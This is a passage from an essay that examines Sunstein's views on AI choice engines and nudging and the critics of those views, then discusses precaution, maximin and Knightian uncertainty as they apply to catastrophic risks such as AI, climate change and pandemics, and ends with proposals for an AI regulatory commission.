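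These examples are convincing, but they involve false beliefs. A driver who understands the petrol costs perfectly and would still rather have the money now need not believe anything false. To call that choice a mistake, Sunstein has to assume that people ought to care about their future selves as much as their present ones, apart from a reasonable discount. In *Brave New World?* he acknowledges that this assumption raises philosophical questions and says he accepts it. McCord is right on this point, because an engine that corrects for present bias would have to make the same assumption on behalf of all its users.

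Sunstein's 2021 article also gives a more careful answer, a Hayekian approach that looks at what people choose when they are informed, choosing actively, paying attention and free of a particular bias. If most drivers switched to more economical cars once they understood the costs, the choice engine's standard would come from drivers' own choices. But Sunstein says this is not quite his own view. He would let welfare override even well-informed choices in important cases, and a choice engine built on his view would need some other standard of what is good for the driver.

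The evidence on cars is also mixed. Some studies find that buyers respond to changes in petrol prices, which suggests they pay attention to fuel costs. Another found that buyers chose no differently after researchers took aggressive steps to inform them about fuel economy. But many people buy ordinary cars when a hybrid would save them money and seems no worse otherwise. Sugden suggests that buyers may reasonably distrust official fuel ratings or rely on their own experience. Sunstein dismisses this as an "explainawaytion", the economist Matthew Rabin's word for explaining away evidence of bias, but agrees that it might be worth testing. He thinks the evidence favours bias, though he admits that "the jury is still out". While the question remains unsettled, an engine that assumes bias risks pushing some drivers toward cars they have good reason not to want.

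*Escaping Paternalism* (2020), by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, is more sceptical still. As Sunstein describes their position, nobody can know what informed and unbiased people would choose, because people differ and much of the relevant knowledge is local. He calls this dogmatic and points to easy cases such as GPS devices and reminders. He also admits that his article on Hayek did not address their arguments about knowledge. Three years later, he cited their book when he conceded that AI might know too little about a particular person's tastes and values.

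AI helps with this problem less than one might expect. A choice engine may have a record of everything a driver has bought, but the record doesn't show which purchases were mistakes. More purchase records will help it predict what the driver will do, but they won't settle what the driver ought to do.

McCord adds that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people choose. He thinks Sunstein has kept Hayek's idea that markets collect knowledge but dropped the idea that taking part in them creates it. People find out what they care about partly by choosing badly and living with the result. This is a good point about tastes, but a weak one about petrol bills, which a calculator can estimate. A driver who follows a choice engine's advice can also still learn from living with the car.

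Libertarians object to the aim as well as the method. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism* on Libertarianism.org, argues that his behavioural economics turns freedom into positive liberty, which means living well by some standard, with the state deciding what is good for citizens. The review holds that freedom should mean being left alone by others. Sunstein's usual answer is that nudges should make people's lives go better "by their own lights", as he put it in The New York Review of Books. That answer works for an AI choice engine that tells a driver what petrol will cost, but it is harder to reconcile with his willingness to let welfare override an informed choice.

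### Dignity, and whether steering is avoidable

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reviewed Sunstein's *Why Nudge?* in The New York Review of Books in 2014. He found most individual nudges sensible but thought they threatened people's self-respect as choosers. Automatic enrolment in a pension takes advantage of people's inertia without teaching them anything about saving. Waldron said he would rather become a better chooser. He also doubted whether officials deserve the trust that nudging requires, since governments sometimes deliberately mislead people.

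Sunstein often replies that some steering is unavoidable. An employer needs some default for workers who never return the pension form, and that default will influence how many of them save. Waldron accepts this. Sunstein has also argued that forcing everyone to choose can be paternalistic, because some people would rather leave the decision to someone else. Both replies work well for pensions but are less persuasive for choice engines. A website has to list cars in some order, but it can do so without modeling the buyer's weaknesses.

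AI could make Waldron's objection weaker or stronger. A choice engine that explained five-year costs might help him become the better chooser he wants to be. But he worried less about any single nudge than about a "nudge-world" where someone has arranged almost every choice. A personal engine for all purchases would come close to that. Anyone can read a pension plan's default and complain about it, but if an engine ranks products differently for each person and changes the rankings as new data arrives, people will find it hard to notice how it is steering them or to compare notes with others. Waldron thought that telling people about nudges might reduce the insult. With a choice engine, that would mean explaining to each user why a product came first.

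Sunstein also thinks that some steering is wrong. In *Brave New World?* he contrasts "dark patterns", design tricks that harm consumers, with "light patterns" that help them. By this standard, requiring three extra clicks is objectionable when it stops people cancelling a useless subscription, but acceptable when it discourages them from choosing a pension with high fees. In his November 2026 essay *Nudging and Its Discontents*, he says that companies' nudges sometimes hurt people and that the worst of these amount to manipulation. Laws against harmful tricks would deal with dishonest sellers but would not satisfy Waldron, who objects to others using his inertia even for his own benefit.

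### Has nudging displaced politics?

Sunstein wrote that essay partly to answer Trevor Jackson. Jackson had argued in the *New York Review of Books* that behavioural economists strengthened free-market thinking and gave the Democratic Party a substitute for politics. He wrote that the party lost a decade or more in which nobody took meaningful action on climate change or inequality, "but a lot of calorie counts got displayed."

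Sunstein answers the historical claim by pointing to the regulations from his White House years, which included strong rules on climate, workplace safety and disability. This is a good reply to the charge that nothing meaningful happened. He adds that nobody thinks governments should only nudge, and that people can support both graphic warnings on cigarettes and high cigarette taxes. But Jackson also complained that Democrats came to treat a struggle over power as a set of technical problems, and a list of regulations doesn't address that.

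Sunstein says that there is no reliable evidence that nudges crowd out stronger measures, and that he hasn't seen it happen "even once" in North America or Europe. His experience is some evidence, but crowding out would be hard to observe from inside government because it would consist largely of laws that nobody proposed. Some behavioural scientists share Jackson's suspicion. According to the publisher's summary of Chater and Loewenstein's *It's on You* (2026), nudges rarely work and divert attention from policies that do.

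Sunstein replies to such doubts that some nudges fail, but plenty have big effects and some have huge ones. He links to two studies as examples, which can show that large effects are possible but not how common they are. Finding that out would require the results of all the nudges governments have tried, including those that nobody published because they did little. His own work also gives a reason for caution about successful nudges, since calorie labels can change what people eat on average while doing little for those who most need help.

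Jackson thinks nudges achieve too little to justify the attention they get, whereas McCord writes that the choice engine's "greatest danger is that it works." Sunstein expects AI to help governments get much better at nudging over the coming decades. If he is right, Jackson's objection will be weaker, and it will matter more who sets a choice engine's goals and whether its users can still manage without it.

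## When should regulators plan for the worst case?

A driver who takes bad advice from a choice engine can buy a different car next time, but regulators also deal with dangers, such as pandemics and climate change, that may not allow a second attempt. Many people would apply the precautionary principle to these dangers. The principle is a family of rules that call for action against a possible serious harm before it is proven. Sunstein has attacked strong versions of it since 2002, but since 2005 he has also defended a limited version for catastrophes.

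### Why strong precaution gives no guidance

Sunstein (2002) accepted weak versions of the precautionary principle in *The Paralyzing Principle*. One appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version requires regulators to act on any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high.

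Sunstein objects to the strong precautionary principle because regulation creates risks of its own. Slow drug approval protects patients from harmful drugs but also keeps useful ones from them. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Regulation may even kill people by making them poorer, since richer people tend to be healthier. His example was a proposed limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, so the limit might also have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year. Sunstein didn't vouch for these estimates. He only needed such deaths to be possible, because under the strong principle a possible harm is enough to rule out a policy. The principle therefore rules out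 both the new limit and the old one, and as Sunstein (2003) wrote in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, it "leads in no direction at all."

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful because people notice only some of the risks. They give losses more weight than missed gains, trust nature too much, and worry more about vivid dangers such as plane crashes than about heat waves. During the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, some people took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably put them in more danger.

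Sunstein is attacking a version of the precautionary principle that has real support. He cites the 1982 UN World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed when people don't fully understand their potential adverse effects. His argument works against that rule, but not against the Rio Declaration or any other version that lets officials weigh the risks of the precaution itself. He also grants that the principle can do some practical good by making officials attend to distant dangers they would otherwise neglect.

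### Sunstein's exceptions for catastrophe

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which no one can assign probabilities. He thought officials facing such risks might do best to follow maximin, and he called the rule appealing whenever uncertainty is present. He also allowed for margins of safety and for precautions against irreversible harms.

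By 2020 he was more guarded. In *Maximin*, the article that calls the rule a terrible idea in general, Sunstein gave four conditions under which it becomes attractive:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that eliminating them may make sense even in terms of expected value.
3. The probability distribution may have "fat tails", in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
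4. The situation is one of Knightian uncertainty.

Sunstein concedes little by supporting worst-case planning when the worst cases are fairly likely, or unlikely but enormous, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating them. His larger concessions are for fat tails and Knightian uncertainty.

Sunstein's description of fat tails is stricter than the usual one, which requires only that extreme outcomes be much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates the usual meaning with share prices. The largest monthly fall in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 26.4 percent, whereas a bell curve with the same average and spread would have produced a largest fall of about 15 percent.

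The shape of the tail matters a great deal for climate policy. Phillips-Robins cites estimates that leave a 5 percent chance of more than five degrees of warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. If the tail is thin, there is little chance of more than about six degrees, but if it is fat, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1 percent. Nobody knows which is right, so a problem with fat tails can also be one of Knightian uncertainty, as Sunstein allows.

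Sunstein extended the exception in his book *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). According to the publisher's description, he argued that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is "too disastrous to contemplate".

### How much should a precaution cost?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited principle in a 2006 essay that Sunstein discusses in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024). Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. In the first, you will either receive $100 or be shot, and in the second, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, he thinks you should take the second.

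Gardiner borrows three conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls: the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options could end in ways they can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that only credible threats count. He thought there was a reasonable case that climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions.

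Sunstein objects that such a limited rule risks being trivial. People obviously should remove a possible catastrophe if doing so costs almost nothing, but real precautions are rarely so cheap. Rapid cuts in emissions, for instance, would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty. He also notes that the example of genetically modified crops now looks badly dated, which is a warning about applying such arguments to new technologies. *There is no core to precaution* makes a different objection to Gardiner, that precautionary practices are too varied for any single decision rule to capture.

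Sunstein nevertheless builds on Gardiner's approach. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Gardiner had said something similar about climate change, describing the costs of action as manageable compared with the possible damage. The two therefore differ more about how much people would lose by taking particular precautions than about the principle.

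The table below shows why the answers matter. The small-loss figures are Sunstein's. The ruin case keeps the same gain but sets the loss at $600 trillion. Phillips-Robins reports this as the minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction by Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar.

| Case | Policy | If the technology is safe | If it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Allow | +$2 billion | −$10 million |
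| Small loss | Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Ruin | Allow | +$2 billion | −$600 trillion |
| Ruin | Ban | 0 | 0 |

A regulator who follows maximin bans the technology in both cases. In the first, the ban gives up a possible $2 billion to avoid a loss of $10 million, and Sunstein thinks the regulator could reasonably refuse to impose it. In the second, the ban looks sensible.

A little algebra shows how far each ban depends on probabilities. Let G be the gain if the technology is safe, L the loss if it is harmful, and p the probability of harm. Allowing the technology has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL, so a ban does better when

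p > G / (G + L)

A ban to prevent the small loss is justified only if harm is more than 99.5 percent likely, while a chance of about 1 in 300,000 is enough to justify one that prevents ruin. An official with no good estimate of p may still be confident about whether it is above or below these thresholds. Sunstein means roughly this when he says that a crude cost-benefit analysis is possible without reliable probabilities.

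The method works less well when the possible gain is also enormous. If the technology that risks ruin might also bring $60 trillion, the threshold for a ban rises to about 9 percent. An official who can't say whether the chance of harm is 1 percent or 30 percent then doesn't know whether to ban it. Sunstein calls such gains "miracles" and considers them a reason to be cautious about regulation. In the hardest cases, he says, no simple rule is defensible and someone has to use judgment.

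He also warns that the costs of precautions add up. A society that spent heavily to prevent each of twenty uncertain catastrophes might have no money left for less extreme dangers that are 90 percent likely.

### Can officials always assign a probability?

Other critics favor even less precaution than Sunstein does. When Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice, John Harsanyi and other economists objected that only people with infinite aversion to risk would follow it. In an example from Phillips-Robins, a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. Because millions of people might take the drug, a regulator who follows maximin must reject it.

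Sunstein raises the objection about infinite risk aversion himself and replies that it doesn't apply under Knightian uncertainty. The drug regulator has a probability and should use it, but people who don't know the odds can avoid the worst case without showing any particular attitude to risk. He concedes that the objection may succeed when officials know the probability falls within a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 percent. He also calls pure Knightian uncertainty "pretty rare" in regulation, so his exception is narrow.

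Many economists doubt that there are situations in which people can't assign probabilities to outcomes. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices reveal one. Someone who takes the subway to work must think a terrorist attack there unlikely. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He also describes an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. You can bet on drawing a blue ball, but nobody can work out from your bet how many blue balls there are.

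Phillips-Robins sides with Friedman. He criticizes the idea of unquantifiable uncertainty in general, and cites Sunstein only to support his point about paralysis. He argues that officials can't avoid betting, since doing nothing is also a choice, so they should try to improve their estimates. Even under maximin, they need at least rough probabilities to decide which threats are plausible enough to count.

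This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to avoid probabilities altogether, including Gardiner, who counts only credible threats. But a rough lower limit is much easier to defend than a precise estimate. In the case of ruin above, officials need only believe that the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 300,000. Sunstein has the better argument when the evidence doesn't settle whether it does, because working out the probability implied by the officials' choice then merely restates the choice.

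### Is precaution consistent with other principles?

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precisely stated precautionary principles conflict with other reasonable rules of choice. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) extended Peterson's results to cases where people can't compare all the probabilities or all the outcomes.

The first result concerns the principle that people should reject whichever option is more likely to lead to catastrophe, and that if two options are equally likely to do so, neither rules out the other. If two power stations have the same small chance of a fatal accident, but one is more likely to produce cheap electricity, the principle allows either. Yet it also seems obvious that, other things being equal, people should choose the option that makes the worse result less likely, which here is the station more likely to produce cheap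 electricity. A defender of precaution can avoid this conflict by letting ordinary benefits break ties, and Stewart acknowledges that some might.

The second result is harder to avoid. It concerns a weaker principle, under which people must reject an option that is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe than an alternative that could lead to an equally bad one, provided neither chance is negligible. This principle is inconsistent with accepting even one such option for its benefits. Peterson's original version required some increase in the chance of catastrophe to exactly balance a better chance of a good result. The philosopher Daniel Steel replied that any way of finding this balance point would be arbitrary. Stewart shows that the contradiction remains without this requirement.

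Neither result applies to Sunstein's limited principle, because he lets benefits count and would use probabilities where officials have them. The results are stronger objections to giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe.

Stewart also explores applying trade-offs and precaution in turn. Officials would first keep every option that does best on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then choose among those options using another rule, such as a cautious one. In the example with a threshold of 9 percent, suppose that reasonable estimates of the probability of harm run from 1 to 30 percent. Allowing and banning the technology would both survive the first step, so officials could use the cautious rule to choose between them. If every estimate were below 9 percent, they would reject the ban at the first step. This would give Sunstein a more definite procedure for some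 of the cases he leaves to judgment, although people would still disagree about which estimates are reasonable.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

In 2005 Sunstein wrote that if aggressive measures against global warming are justified, one reason is that the risks are potentially catastrophic and science can't assign probabilities to the worst cases. In his 2024 paper on Knightian uncertainty, he wrote almost the same sentence about AI. He also doubted that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

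Sunstein doesn't conclude that regulators should apply maximin to AI. He warns that eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. But he ends the paper by endorsing strong protective measures where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI among the possible cases and accepts that this approach may produce too many precautions.

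In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a Lawfare article, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) goes further and calls AI a "prime example" of a technology that warrants a maximin strategy. He is answering the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, who think governments shouldn't act on such uncertain risks, and he doesn't mention Sunstein. He says most AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more.

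Tokson also argues that experts can estimate this risk by multiplying the chances that AI will surpass people, that its goals will conflict with theirs, and that people will then die out. If the three chances were 50, 40 and 50 percent, the result would be 10 percent. This argument helps him answer critics who call the estimates baseless, but it weakens his case for maximin. The more officials can trust such an estimate, the less reason they have to ignore probabilities, and a 10 percent risk might justify a good deal of regulation even under ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

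He also says little about what regulation would cost, which matters to both Gardiner's and Sunstein's arguments. His example of a sensible first step, California's proposed SB 1047, would have required only basic safety measures from developers of the most advanced models. Those measures would cost much less than a ban. They would make a catastrophe less likely but not impossible, so an official who compares only worst cases has no reason to prefer them to doing nothing. The case for them depends on how much they lower the probability of catastrophe.

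Phillips-Robins argues that maximin can't guide the choice between pandemic policies, because no policy removes the possibility of disaster. Sometimes caution also carries a catastrophic risk. AI might destroy humanity or cure its worst diseases, and research on new pathogens might cause the next pandemic or help to stop it. Sunstein's paralysis argument, which he used against the strong precautionary principle in 2002, therefore applies to his own exception too. The exception is useful only when one option's worst case is clearly less terrible than the others'.

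Cost-benefit analysis is also hard to apply to extinction. If extinction is valued as a $600 trillion loss, lowering the risk by one in a million is worth $600 million, and lowering it by one in a billion is worth $600,000. Few officials could tell which of these a safety programme had achieved. Phillips-Robins worries that tiny, unreliable probabilities will dominate policy, so that the mere suggestion that a project could cause extinction is enough to stop it. He wants agencies to start with the numbers, treat them as indications, and also make a convincing case in words. Although he objects to maximin, his position is fairly close to Sunstein's, which also relies on rough magnitudes and judgment.

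### An AI Regulatory Commission

Sunstein (2026) argued in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, a September post on his Substack, that the United States needs such a body now, though he called its details tentative. He preferred a five-member commission independent of the president, but thought Congress probably lacked the constitutional authority to make it independent. The commission could investigate companies, require reports, make rules and impose penalties. He was unsure whether it should license AI.

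Sunstein suggested that the commission might generally have to consider costs and benefits when it makes rules. Under his proposal, it could also issue emergency rules and orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", probably subject to court review. He didn't mention maximin or say how likely a catastrophe must be before the commission could use its emergency powers. The commissioners and judges would therefore have to settle much of what he and his critics dispute.

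Six days later, Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, rejected the idea that America should regulate AI only if China does. The Clean Air Act didn't need to wait for a Chinese equivalent, because it prevents harm at home. Cuts in greenhouse gases, whose effects are global, bring Americans some benefit even if other countries do nothing. He thought AI rules, such as those that protect cybersecurity, could also benefit Americans without matching rules in China, provided they don't hold back AI that would defend against attacks.

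Matt Reardon objected in a comment on the post that AI differs from pollution. Many people in the debate assume that the first to pass a certain level of capability will win almost everything, and that the race to get there carries a small chance of disaster for everyone. Reardon accepted that some rules make sense whatever China does, but said the current debate is mostly about rules strong enough to protect people from extinction.

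The comment exposes a weakness in the comparison with climate change, though not in Sunstein's case for domestic rules on matters such as fraud and cybersecurity. Each ton of carbon that Americans don't emit reduces the damage a little. But if an American company decides not to build a dangerous system and a Chinese company then builds it, Americans may face the same worst case and have less influence over it. Sunstein accepts that an agreement with China is important, and rules meant to prevent extinction depend on one far more than rules against fraud do.
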